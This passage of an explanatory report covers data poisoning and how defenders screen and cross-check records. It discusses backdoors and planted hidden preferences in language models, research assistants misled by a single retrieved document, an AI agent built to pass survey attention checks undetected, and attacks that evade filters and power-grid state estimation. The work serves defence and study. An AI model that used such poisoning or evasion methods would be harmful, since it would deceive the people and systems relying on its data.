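A possible explanation for both results is that the share of false records matters where honest records address the same point, and the number of false records matters where none do. This is an inference, since neither team tested it.

Suppose n<sub>q</sub> honest records bear on a particular question q. The share that matters for that question is then

m / (n<sub>q</sub> + m)

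In *Layer of Truth*, n<sub>q</sub> is large unless the false share is close to 100%. For the trigger in the 250-document experiments, n<sub>q</sub> is zero, so the attacker's share is 100% even when the training data includes billions of tokens on other subjects. The attacker only needs enough repetitions for the model to learn the pattern. The travel-time service works the same way, since honest reports about other roads don't correct false reports about this one. When Wang and colleagues tested Waze on an empty highway, one slow virtual car was enough to mislead it.

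The two experiments differ in other ways that might explain the results. Souly and colleagues mainly trained new models and hid a few documents among ordinary text. Churina and colleagues updated models that already knew the facts, and used no other text. They also measured a preference between two answers, which may respond to data differently than a backdoor does. A direct test would use the same model throughout and separately vary the number of false records and the number of honest records that contradict them. Several other studies test parts of the explanation.

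Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how true and false records compete when a model has no prior knowledge. He trained models from scratch on maths problems, with some solutions correct and others following a consistent wrong rule. When the two were equally common, the models showed almost no preference. When 60% of the solutions were wrong, the model preferred the wrong one in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were wrong, it preferred the wrong one in 90%. This supports the first half of the explanation, though only in small models and a narrow domain. When half the records were false, the Qwen2.5 models gave false answers in less than a third of cases, probably because they had already learned the truth.

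Wrong solutions did less harm when their errors were random, just as scattered errors distort the average less than errors in the same direction. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution kept 59% of the probability even though half of the solutions were wrong.

The study by Graf and colleagues bears on the second half. They trained models of different sizes on web text that contained a little invented praise for one brand over another, for example Citroën over Renault. They then checked how often a model rated a sentence that favoured the promoted brand as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so multiplying by the poisoned share gives the approximate number of false tokens:

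| Model size (parameters) | False share of tokens | False tokens | Shift towards the promoted brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar counts produced similar shifts, even though the shares differed by a factor of ten. The web probably contains few honest documents that compare these brands directly, so the explanation predicts this result. But the larger models may also learn more from each false token, which would offset some of the dilution. Later fine-tuning on clean data removed much of the shift, especially in the larger models.

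An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to counteract all of its honest data, so the poisoned share of the data should matter here. Halder and colleagues found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of that share. Their result is consistent with this, but they compared models trained on the same amount of data, so the share and the number of poisoned records again rose together.

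Changing a fact that a model has already learned takes more documents than planting a backdoor that no other documents mention. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact in a trained model typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more when the fact was less plausible. Adding documents also brings diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts and measured how often it treated them as true. The rate rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

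The result hardest to reconcile with this explanation is that clean data can help the attacker, which Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When they added the patch to other digits, the classifier called them 7 in 9.8% of cases. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

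This is probably because the poisoned images alone don't show whether the label 7 goes with the digits or with the patch, and the clean images rule out the digits. Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect when they fine-tuned a language model. 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone, but triggered the unwanted behaviour in 72% of responses after the team mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same task. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

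So honest records have to contradict the false belief itself to counteract it. A correct label on an unpatched digit concerns the same subject but doesn't contradict a false belief about patches. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data separately may also find it harmless when it isn't.

### Records that a system consults

These thresholds apply to records that a model learns from. A system that looks up documents to answer a question can be much easier to mislead, because it reads only a few of them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six configurations of AI research assistants, which gather sources and write a report. None of them reached the false conclusion without misleading documents, but with one such document they reached it in 54.7% of cases on average. The average rose only to 61.0% with three misleading documents and was 58.3% with five.

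For such a system, the defender should assume that one false record may be enough to do harm if the system retrieves it. Neither the 250-document result nor the size of the model's training data is a reason to think that more would be needed.

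## Screening the records of a single stream

Once a defender knows how many false records would do harm, the next step is to remove as many as possible before the system learns from them. A screen is a rule that scores each record, then discards the suspicious ones or holds them for review. Researchers call this data sanitisation. Most screens come from anomaly detection, the statistical search for records that differ from the rest. They need only one stream, so a service can use them even when it has no second stream for comparison.

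### How the main screens work

The simplest screens are fixed rules about the range and format of a record. The travel-time service could reject a report with yesterday's date, or one that implies a speed of 300 mph. The defender only needs to know what is possible, and an attacker can't loosen the rules by sending more data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives the example of a text classifier that accepts only documents made up of approved words. These rules catch faulty devices and careless attackers, but not the 20-minute reports, because a real traffic jam could produce those too.

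Distance screens use the data to estimate what an ordinary record looks like. The defender calculates the centre of the records (for a classifier, one centre per class) and discards any record beyond a set distance from it. This requires no verified records, but false ones can distort the calculation. With the 100 false reports included, the average is 10.91 minutes and the standard deviation rises from 2 to 3.45. A rule that discards anything more than three standard deviations above the average would accept reports of up to 21.3 minutes, so all 100 would pass. With the previous day's clean figures, the limit would have been 16 minutes. The service could instead use the median and the median distance from it, scaled to match a standard deviation. The limit would then be about 17 minutes, even with the false reports included.

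A single centre describes the data poorly if they form several groups, such as daytime and night-time travel times. A nearest-neighbour screen instead measures the distance from each record to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour, and discards the record if that distance is large. It would catch one strange report but not 100 identical ones, since each of those has 99 neighbours at distance zero.

Researchers working on spam filters proposed a screen called reject on negative impact, which tests how a record affects the model. The defender trains a model on a small trusted set, trains it again with one new record added, and compares the two on other trusted records. If the new record makes the results worse, the defender discards it. Suppose the service starts with 20 trusted reports that average 10 minutes. Adding a false report of 20 minutes raises the average to 10.48, which is easy to notice,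 but a false report of 12 minutes raises it only to 10.10, the same as an honest 12-minute report would.

This screen therefore catches records that do obvious damage by themselves. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, say that it works against some attacks but takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to retrain the model for every record. It can also overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features. It misses records that do harm only in combination with others, such as the poisoned examples in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, which had no effect until the team added clean ones.

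A defender can also compare new records with examples that someone has already verified. Most methods of this kind use only clean examples, often between 100 and 1,000 of them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a much smaller set that also includes some examples known to be false. Their method converts each image into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar images have similar lists. The suspicion score of a new image x is then

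Σ w<sub>j</sub> g<sub>j</sub> / Σ w<sub>j</sub>

where g<sub>j</sub> is 1 if verified example j is false and 0 if it is clean, and the weight w<sub>j</sub> is larger the more closely the example resembles x. On a standard image dataset with 500 false images, the method found at least 480 in every test of attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

The verified examples are hard to get. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the false images that had correct labels but subtly altered content. The defender must also have found a few false records already, so the method is most useful after an investigation has confirmed an attack. A defender who has never found one could create examples of known attacks and train a detector on those. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*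 (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) tests this approach on 176,200 images, but with only three kinds of attack, and a new attack may not resemble any of them.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even an accurate screen can flag more honest records than false ones, because false records are usually rare. Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 records are false, and a screen catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 950 false records and 9,990 honest ones, so about 91% of the flagged records are honest.

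| | False records | Honest records |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 |

The screen flags 10,940 records, of which 950 are false, so about 9% of its alarms are right. In general, if a fraction ε of the records are false, and the screen catches a fraction t of these and wrongly flags a fraction f of the honest ones, the fraction of correct alarms is

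εt / (εt + (1 − ε)f)

For half of the alarms in this example to be correct, the screen would have to flag no more than about one in 1,050 honest records. Raising t from 95% to 100% would barely help.

How much this matters depends on what the defender does with flagged records. If someone spends a minute on each, the review takes 182 hours. If the system deletes them, the attacker's share falls from 0.1% to about 0.005%, but 1% of the honest data is lost too. Deletion may be worthwhile for a language model with plenty of text, but it is less suitable for the travel-time service, which could lose reports of real delays, as it would with a cap.

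A second screen can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 903 false records and 100 honest ones fail both screens, so about 90% of the records that fail both are false. But two screens that both look for unusual values will probably flag many of the same honest records, which makes the gain much smaller.

### False records that look ordinary

The base-rate example assumes that the screen catches 95% of false records, whatever the attacker does. An attacker who knows about the screen can choose records that pass it.

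Steinhardt and colleagues tested how much damage such an attacker could do. They gave the defender an idealised distance screen that used the true centre of each class, and the attacker full knowledge of the screen and the clean data. On two image datasets, the classifier's error stayed at or below 4%, even after the attacker added false records equal to 30% of the honest ones. On film reviews from IMDB, adding only 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%.

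They explain the difference by the large number of features in the reviews, many of them irrelevant. A simple calculation shows why this helps the attacker. If a record has 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, its squared distance from the centre is typically 10,000, give or take 141. Moving one feature by ten standard deviations would be obvious if it were the only feature, but here it adds only 100 to the squared distance, so the record still looks ordinary.

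Koh, Steinhardt and Liang then attacked five screens that a defender could use in practice (*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, 2018). Two screens discarded records far from the class centres, and a third discarded records far from their neighbours. The fourth discarded records that a fitted model predicted badly, and the fifth discarded records that did not follow the main patterns in the data. Earlier attacks had failed because they were not designed to evade such screens. Koh and colleagues coordinated their false records so that each looked normal. Again adding only 3% false records, they raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of the film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Their attacker also knew the test data, so these increases are closer to the worst case than to what a defender should expect.

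Screens still make an attack harder. Paudice and colleagues found that records designed to do the most damage to a model are often so unusual that a simple outlier filter removes them. False labels on otherwise normal records do less damage to an unprotected model but are much harder to detect. Similarly, if a screen blocks 20-minute reports, the attacker on the road has to use 12-minute ones and needs 334 reports instead of 53 to divert the traffic.

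Online surveys have long relied on a different screen, the attention check, a question with an obvious answer that a careless respondent or a crude bot will get wrong. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers, simulates reading time and mouse movements, and makes typing mistakes. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. When a question asked for something few people can do, such as reciting the US Constitution, it usually declined to try.

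Westwood also calculated how many of these answers it would have taken to change the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 of these answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the other candidate ahead by more than the margin of error.

These numbers are small mostly because the race was close. If one candidate leads by a fraction L among n respondents, and the poll doesn't weight its answers, reversing the lead takes just over Ln false answers. With 1,599 respondents, that means 16 false answers for a one-point lead and 160 for a ten-point lead. In a close race, each false answer can look normal, and so can the poll's result.

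Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing separate checks is much easier than staying on a survey panel undetected, because the company tracks each respondent's devices and behaviour over time. Westwood tested only the former. They also point out that he withheld his code, so others can't reproduce the result. The objection about panels is sound, although the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply and two of them have ties to Prolific, which runs such a panel. Westwood himself says that an attacker would need accounts that the panel then selects, and that polls which recruit by random dialling or postal address are probably immune.

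*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what screens can catch. The study gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent, and to respondents on seven platforms. Five tests worked well, including one that analysed typing and one that hid instructions in text only a machine would read. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five. Six agents whose designers had not seen the survey failed every time, and so did autonomous agents using an improved version of Westwood's instructions. On the platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% on Amazon's MTurk.

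The share of flagged respondents who are honest people also depends on how common AI agents are. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people everywhere, about 3.7% of Prolific's respondents were agents, and nearly four in ten of those flagged were honest people. On MTurk, only about 4% of those flagged were honest people. These estimates are rough, because the 2.4% comes from just five wrongly flagged people, and people at home may fail for reasons that don't arise in person, such as looking up answers.

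One designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The tests never caught the resulting agent, although it did not attempt one of the five, an automated check for bots. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to earn money. That should deter people who cheat for the payment, but not someone who wants to influence an election. Running the agent for 97 answers would cost about $600, plus the cost of designing it and getting the accounts onto the panel. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers vary their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

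### Slow drift

Many screens have to keep learning because normal values change over time. A screen that still used last year's travel times would reject genuine reports after a change in the speed limit. But if a screen learns from the records it accepts, an attacker can gradually change what it accepts.

Steinhardt and colleagues observed a version of this without any gradual change. When their screen calculated the class centres from the contaminated data, false records equal to 30% of the honest ones raised the error on one of the two image datasets to 40%, whereas the idealised screen guaranteed an error of no more than 7%. When false records equalled 5% or less of the honest ones, the ordinary screen still protected both datasets.

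Papernot and colleagues report that attackers have often used slow drift against spam filters and network intrusion detectors. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that learned the main patterns of traffic on a large computer network and raised an alarm when traffic departed from them. The detector relearned these patterns every week, so an attacker who planned to flood part of the network could add a little extra traffic each week beforehand, until the detector treated the flood as normal. The researchers called this a boiling-frog attack. Their defence replaced the detector's pattern-finding method with a robust one.

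Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can move a screen that measures distance from a centre. Suppose the screen accepts any report within r minutes of the centre, then moves the centre 1/n of the way towards it. The most effective false report is r minutes from the centre, so each one moves the centre by r/n minutes. If no honest reports arrive, the attacker can keep moving the centre at this rate indefinitely.

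Honest reports pull the centre back. If the attacker's share is ε and the centre has already moved by x, the average change per report is

[εr − (1 − ε)x] / n

The centre stops moving when this is zero, which happens at

x = εr / (1 − ε)

With r at 4 minutes and an attacker's share of 9.1%, the centre moves by at most 0.4 minutes, however long the attack lasts.

This result assumes that the screen accepts every honest report. But as the centre moves up, the screen starts to reject some of the lower honest reports, so they do less to limit the rise. If the honest reports follow a normal curve, the centre of the travel-time screen would settle about 0.55 minutes too high. Above an attacker's share of about 26%, it would not settle at all, because the screen would reject so many honest reports that the rest could not stop the rise. On the back road, with 50 honest reports a day, 18 false ones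 would be enough to cause this. The defender should therefore watch how many reports the screen rejects, since a steady rise may mean that it has started to exclude honest ones.

A screen that never forgets is harder to move. If its centre is the average of every report it has ever accepted, starting with n honest ones, moving it by x takes

n(e<sup>x/r</sup> − 1)

false reports when no new honest ones arrive. With 1,000 honest reports, the attacker needs about 1,700 to move the centre by 4 minutes and 6,400 to move it by 8. With the forgetful screen, the figures are 1,000 and 2,000. But a screen that never forgets is also slow to accept a real change on the road.

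### The cumulative-sum test

Instead of judging each record or each day separately, a defender can add up small deviations over time. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. Each day it changes to

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − μ − k)

where x<sub>t</sub> is the day's average, μ is the expected average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Random errors cancel out over time and the allowance keeps pulling the total back to zero, but a lasting shift larger than k makes it grow. A second total with the signs reversed detects averages that are too low.

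On the main road, the daily average of 1,000 honest reports has a standard deviation of about 0.063 minutes if traffic conditions stay the same. Common settings for the cumulative-sum test are half a standard deviation for k and five standard deviations for h. A single-day test instead raises an alarm when the day's average is more than three standard deviations too high. Suppose the attacker sends six reports of 20 minutes every day, which raises the average by 0.06 minutes. The single-day test takes about 50 days on average to raise an alarm, and the cumulative-sum test takes about 11.

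An attacker who knows the test can do better than this by staying just below the alarm level. Detection rates are then a poor measure, because the test never detects this attacker at all. Urbina and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed asking how far an attacker can move the system without raising an alarm, and setting this against the average time between false alarms. On the road, the comparison looks like this:

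| | Single-day test | Cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 740 days | 930 days |
| Largest lasting shift without an alarm | 0.19 minutes | 0.03 minutes |

The cumulative-sum test is better on both measures. The attacker can exceed 0.03 minutes for a while, but the total then approaches h and the attacker has to slow down.

Neither shift would do any harm here, but conditions on a real road change from day to day. If the daily average has a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, the largest lasting shifts become 1.5 minutes for the single-day test and 0.25 minutes for the cumulative-sum test. Only the cumulative-sum test would then keep the bias below the half-minute that diverts drivers to the side street. Even that test works only if the attacker can't influence μ. If the service recalculates μ from recent reports, a slow drift in those reports will shift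 μ too.

Electricity use varies enough to cause problems for this test. Bhattacharjee and Das (2018), in *Detection and Forensics against Stealthy Data Falsification in Smart Metering Infrastructure*, studied several years of readings from 800 houses in Texas. Average use differed widely between days and years, and even without an attack the daily average was often more than 130 watts from its smoothed trend. In a network of 200 meters, an attacker who controlled 80 and changed each one's reading by 325 watts would move the average by 130 watts, a shift that this variation could hide. The falsified electricity use would be worth about $75 a day at US prices.

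Bhattacharjee and Das instead monitor a more stable quantity, the ratio of the harmonic mean of the readings to their ordinary mean. The harmonic mean gives more weight to small values, so the ratio falls when readings spread apart. If two meters both read 1,000 watts, the ratio is 1. If an attacker changes them to 700 and 1,300, the ordinary mean stays the same but the ratio falls to 0.91. They add up how far the ratio strays outside its normal range over several days, and raise an alarm if the total is too large. They report very few false alarms, but they had to simulate the attacks because records of real ones are hard to find.

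### Recent results on filtering

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is probably the strongest recent result in favour of filtering. It filters collections of images paired with text, and is based on the idea that an attacker can make each false record look normal but still needs the records to push the model in the same direction. The method therefore looks for patterns across the whole collection, such as a phrase that recurs beside otherwise unrelated images. It ranks the records on several measures of such patterns and removes those that rank near the top on more than one. The defender doesn't need to know how many records are false.

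Across 19 attack set-ups, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the false records and 5.4% of the honest ones. After this filtering, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the set-ups. If 0.1% of a collection were false and these rates still held, only about 2% of the removed records would be false, so the method suits developers with data to spare. Li and colleagues also report that it removes data unnecessarily from clean collections and fails against some attackers who know exactly how it works.

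*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on filters. Its datasets for fine-tuning gave language models a hidden preference for a chosen person, country or religion. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. One defence was a language model that was given a description of how the attack worked and what its target was. Another was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the false records. It identified the right category only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five categories.

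Li and colleagues assume that an effective attack usually leaves a pattern in the data that a filter can find. The *Phantom Transfer* datasets must also contain a pattern, since models learned from it, but none of the tested defences could use it to remove the attack. The two studies used different kinds of data and different attacks, so they don't show whether the *TraceGuard* approach would have done better.

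In most of Draganov and colleagues' experiments, every record in the dataset came from the attacker. When they mixed in clean records, the effect depended on the attacker's share of the dataset rather than on the number of false records. The result therefore matters most to a developer who takes a whole dataset from one supplier, and less to one who collects records from many contributors. A developer with a single supplier has to decide whether to trust it, since inspecting the records may reveal nothing. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking provenance and testing the finished model as well as filtering. Their own tests of finished models sometimes detected an attack, but less often when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

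## Comparing streams that report on the same facts

Cross-checking can expose false records that look ordinary enough to pass a screen. A single phone report of 12 minutes wouldn't look suspicious. But if 833 such reports raise the phone average to 10.91 minutes while the roadside sensors still average 10, either one of the streams is wrong or the two aren't measuring the same thing.

### What a defender can compare

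The simplest comparison uses two streams that measure the same quantity, as the phones and sensors do on this road.

A defender can also check whether parts add up to a total. The electricity meters in a group of houses should together record what a meter on their supply line records, minus the power lost in the wires. In Bhattacharjee and Das's network of 200 meters, an attacker who lowered 80 readings by 325 watts each would leave 26 kilowatts unaccounted for. *Data integrity validation framework for distribution system operations* (Guo, Ten and Jirutitijaroen, 2011) proposed a check of this kind, which compares household readings with readings from the network that supplies them and gives each meter a credibility score. Comparing totals can't reveal an attacker who shifts recorded consumption from one house to another, because the sum stays the same.

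Sometimes the streams measure different things, but a physical or accounting law connects them. A warehouse's closing stock, for example, should equal its opening stock plus deliveries minus sales. When nobody knows an exact law, the defender can learn the usual relationship from past data. Hau and Lupu (2019), in *Exploiting correlations to detect false data injections in low-density wireless sensor networks*, did this for networks with few sensors, of different kinds, and treated a break in the correlations as a sign of false data. A break in a learned relationship is weaker evidence of false data than a violation of a law, because an unusual but genuine event can also break the relationship.

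### Testing the gap between two averages

Even when every record is honest, two averages rarely agree exactly, because each has some random error. The defender therefore has to compare the gap with its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the gap. If the streams have n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> records, with standard deviations s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, the standard error is

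√(s<sub>1</sub>²/n<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>²/n<sub>2</sub>)

The phones send 1,000 honest reports a day and the sensors send 400. If both have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, this gives

√(4/1,000 + 4/400) = 0.118 minutes

The attacker's 100 reports of 20 minutes create a gap of 0.91 minutes, nearly eight standard errors, which is far too large to be due to chance. As with a distance screen, the service should calculate its standard deviations from a clean period, because the contaminated reports would raise the standard error to 0.144 minutes.

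Suppose the service raises an alarm when the gap exceeds three standard errors, or 0.35 minutes. The formula for the bias of an average then gives the smallest attack that reaches this limit:

m = (0.35 × 1,000) / (10 − 0.35) ≈ 37 false reports

An attack of exactly this size sets off the alarm on about half of days, because random error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. If the attack continues for five days, the chance of at least one alarm is about 97%. The attacker needs 53 reports to divert traffic to the side street, and an attack that large would set off the alarm on about nine days in ten.

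Random error alone causes a false alarm about once in 370 days. That is acceptable for one road, but a service that monitors 1,000 roads would have nearly three false alarms a day. Raising the limit to four standard errors would reduce this to about one every 16 days, and would increase the smallest detectable attack only to 50 reports.

These calculations assume that honest phones and honest sensors agree on average, but they may not. Suppose a road takes 12 minutes in the rush hour and 9 minutes at other times. A stream with half its readings from the rush hour averages 10.5 minutes, while one with a third averages 10. If the service knows only that such differences may put the sensors off by up to half a minute, it has to ignore gaps of up to 0.85 minutes, and the smallest attack it can detect rises to about 94 reports. Collecting more data would reduce the standard error, but not the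 half-minute allowance for honest differences.

The table compares how many false reports the test can detect with how many it takes to shift the phone average by half a minute, which was enough to divert the traffic.

| Situation | Honest phone reports | Sensor readings | Smallest visible shift | False reports needed to reach it | False reports needed for a half-minute shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
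| Main road | 1,000 | 400 | 0.35 minutes | 37 | 53 |
| Main road, sensors may be half a minute off | 1,000 | 400 | 0.85 minutes | 94 | 53 |
| Main road, few sensor readings | 1,000 | 10 | 1.91 minutes | 236 | 53 |
| Back road | 50 | 400 | 0.90 minutes | 5 | 3 |

In every case but the top one, the attacker can do harm before the test is likely to detect the attack. So a second stream isn't enough by itself, and the defender also has to work out whether the comparison is sensitive enough to detect a harmful attack.

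The service can recover much of the lost sensitivity by comparing the streams under the same conditions. It could compare rush-hour phone reports with rush-hour sensor readings, do the same for the other hours, and then average the gaps. If a steady difference remains, it can subtract that difference, provided it measured it before the attack began and doesn't update the measurement with recent data.

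Cross-checking also helps when travel times vary from day to day, as they do on a real road. In the earlier example, the daily average had a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, and an attacker could shift it by 1.5 minutes without triggering the single-day test. When rain slows the road, both the phones and the sensors record the delay, so it cancels out when the service subtracts one average from the other. The limit for a single day therefore returns to 0.35 minutes. If the service applies the cumulative-sum test to the daily gaps, the largest lasting shift an attacker can make without triggering an alarm is about 0.06 minutes, compared with 0.25 when the service tested the phone data alone.

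A robust estimate, such as the median, can make the comparison less sensitive. The attacker's 100 reports move the phone median by only about 0.25 minutes. If the honest records follow a normal curve, the standard error of the gap between the two medians is about 0.148 minutes, so this shift is less than two standard errors and would usually go undetected. The service could use the median to answer drivers and the average to look for attacks.

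### False data injection in power grids

Power engineers have used a more general version of this test for decades. A grid's control centre can't directly measure everything about the network's condition, so it collects readings from many meters and finds the condition that fits them best, a calculation called state estimation. The readings are redundant, meaning there are more of them than unknown quantities, so they can contradict one another.

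Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can exploit this test. They had published a first version in 2009. Despite the name, the attacker replaces genuine meter readings instead of adding extra ones. Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model of the grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities (the state), and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that gives the reading each meter should show for any state. Its entries depend on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The control centre calculates the best-fitting state x̂ by least squares, giving more weight to more accurate meters. It then calculates the residuals, z − Hx̂, which are the differences between the actual readings and those the fitted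 state implies. If their overall size exceeds a threshold, the control centre raises an alarm.

Suppose two lines carry 3 and 5 units of power, and a third meter records their total, 8. The unknown quantities are the flows on the two lines, so n is 2 and m is 3. If the meters are equally accurate, the test works as follows:

| Readings | Best-fitting flows | Residuals | Overall size of the residuals |
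|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 8 (true) | 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 8 (one changed) | 3.67, 4.67 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.33 | 0.58 |
| 4, 5, 9 (two changed) | 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

When the attacker changes only one reading, the readings no longer add up. The control centre can tell that something is wrong, but it can't tell which meter is wrong because all three residuals are the same size. When the attacker also changes the total to 9, the readings agree perfectly with a false state.

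The same thing happens in a grid of any size. Let a be the list of changes to the readings. The attacker picks an error c to add to the estimated state, and changes each reading by the amount that this error would cause, so that

a = Hc

Least squares then gives the estimate x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

These are the residuals that the control centre would have calculated without the attack. If the true readings would have passed, the false ones also pass, whatever the threshold and however large c is. In the example, c is (1, 0) and a is (1, 0, 1).

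The travel-time comparison has the same weakness. The phone average and the sensor average both estimate the true travel time, which is unknown, so comparing them can't detect an attacker who raises both by the same amount.

The residual test was designed for faults, whose errors are rarely consistent with one another. Dán and Sandberg, in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, note that power engineers had long known that this kind of analysis can't detect certain errors. Liu and colleagues' contribution was to show how an attacker could produce such errors deliberately, even with access to only some of the meters.

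### Which meters to protect

Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable change. In the three-meter example, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. An attacker who controls the two line meters, for instance, could report 4 and 4, which still add up to 8. An attacker who controls fewer meters may also succeed, depending on which meters they are. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was usually enough to change one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

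The defender can close this gap by protecting enough meters to determine the whole state from their readings alone. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a set is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks in the linear model. The set needs n meters, chosen so that no meter's reading can be calculated from the others. In the example, any two of the three meters are enough. If the attacker can't change the 5 or the 8, the first line must be carrying 3, and a reading of 4 would conflict with them. If only one meter were protected, the attacker could still change the other two together without being detected.

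The protected meters have measurement error, so a false change smaller than that error could go undetected. Protection has to cover both the meter and its connection to the control centre.

In a large grid, n may be in the hundreds or thousands. Dán and Sandberg point out that a single unit often transmits all the readings from a substation, so an operator can protect them all at once. In grids where each substation connects to only a few others, the number of units to protect is much smaller than n. For operators who can't afford to protect that many units, they propose finding, for each reading, the smallest number of readings an attacker would have to change to falsify it, and adding protection where it raises these numbers most.

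In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) calculated how many readings an attacker would have to change to falsify a given reading undetected in a network of 14 substations. About a third of the readings required only three or four changes, others required more than 20, and some were impossible to falsify undetected. Adding every possible meter made attacks harder but didn't rule them out. A defender with a limited budget therefore can't judge a system's security by its number of meters, because another unprotected meter may only add one more reading for the attacker to change.

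Other defences add information that isn't in the readings. *An Integrated Detection System Against False Data Injection Attacks* (Yu, Griffith and colleagues, 2014) combines a search for anomalies, which catches large and sudden injections, with watermarking to catch subtle changes. Watermarking marks genuine data in a way that an attacker can't easily reproduce.

### How feasible the grid attack is

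Teixeira and colleagues also tested the attack on real control-centre software connected to a simulated network. They targeted the reading for a line that normally carries 260 megawatts. When they changed only this reading, the software accepted an error of 20 megawatts but detected and removed errors above 30. When they changed seven readings in five substations together, it accepted errors of up to 150 megawatts without an alarm. At 200 megawatts, the software could no longer find a solution.

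The attack used a simplified linear model of the grid, while real software uses a nonlinear one, so the attack worked even though the algebra no longer guaranteed it would. At 150 megawatts, the number of warnings about what would happen if a piece of equipment failed rose from 2 to 27, which might have led an operator to take unnecessary action.

The attacker in this test knew a lot about the network and could write to equipment in several substations. Liu and colleagues regard both conditions as hard to meet. Usually only the control centre has the current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and faults, and many meters are in guarded places. They also say that experienced operators may notice a problem that the software misses.

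Two preprints suggest different answers about how much an attacker needs to know. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) finds that when the grid model is nonlinear, it is almost impossible to recover the structure needed for a complete attack from readings alone. But an attacker may not need all of that structure. In simulations reported in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), attacks based only on readings from compromised sensors passed one standard residual test about 83% of the time and another about 86% of the time.

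Deceiving the control centre is also easier than damaging the grid. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a Texas-sized grid with 2,000 buses (connection points). Its operators followed the usual rule that the grid must keep working if any one component fails. The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the operators' procedures, but no attack overloaded a line under normal conditions.

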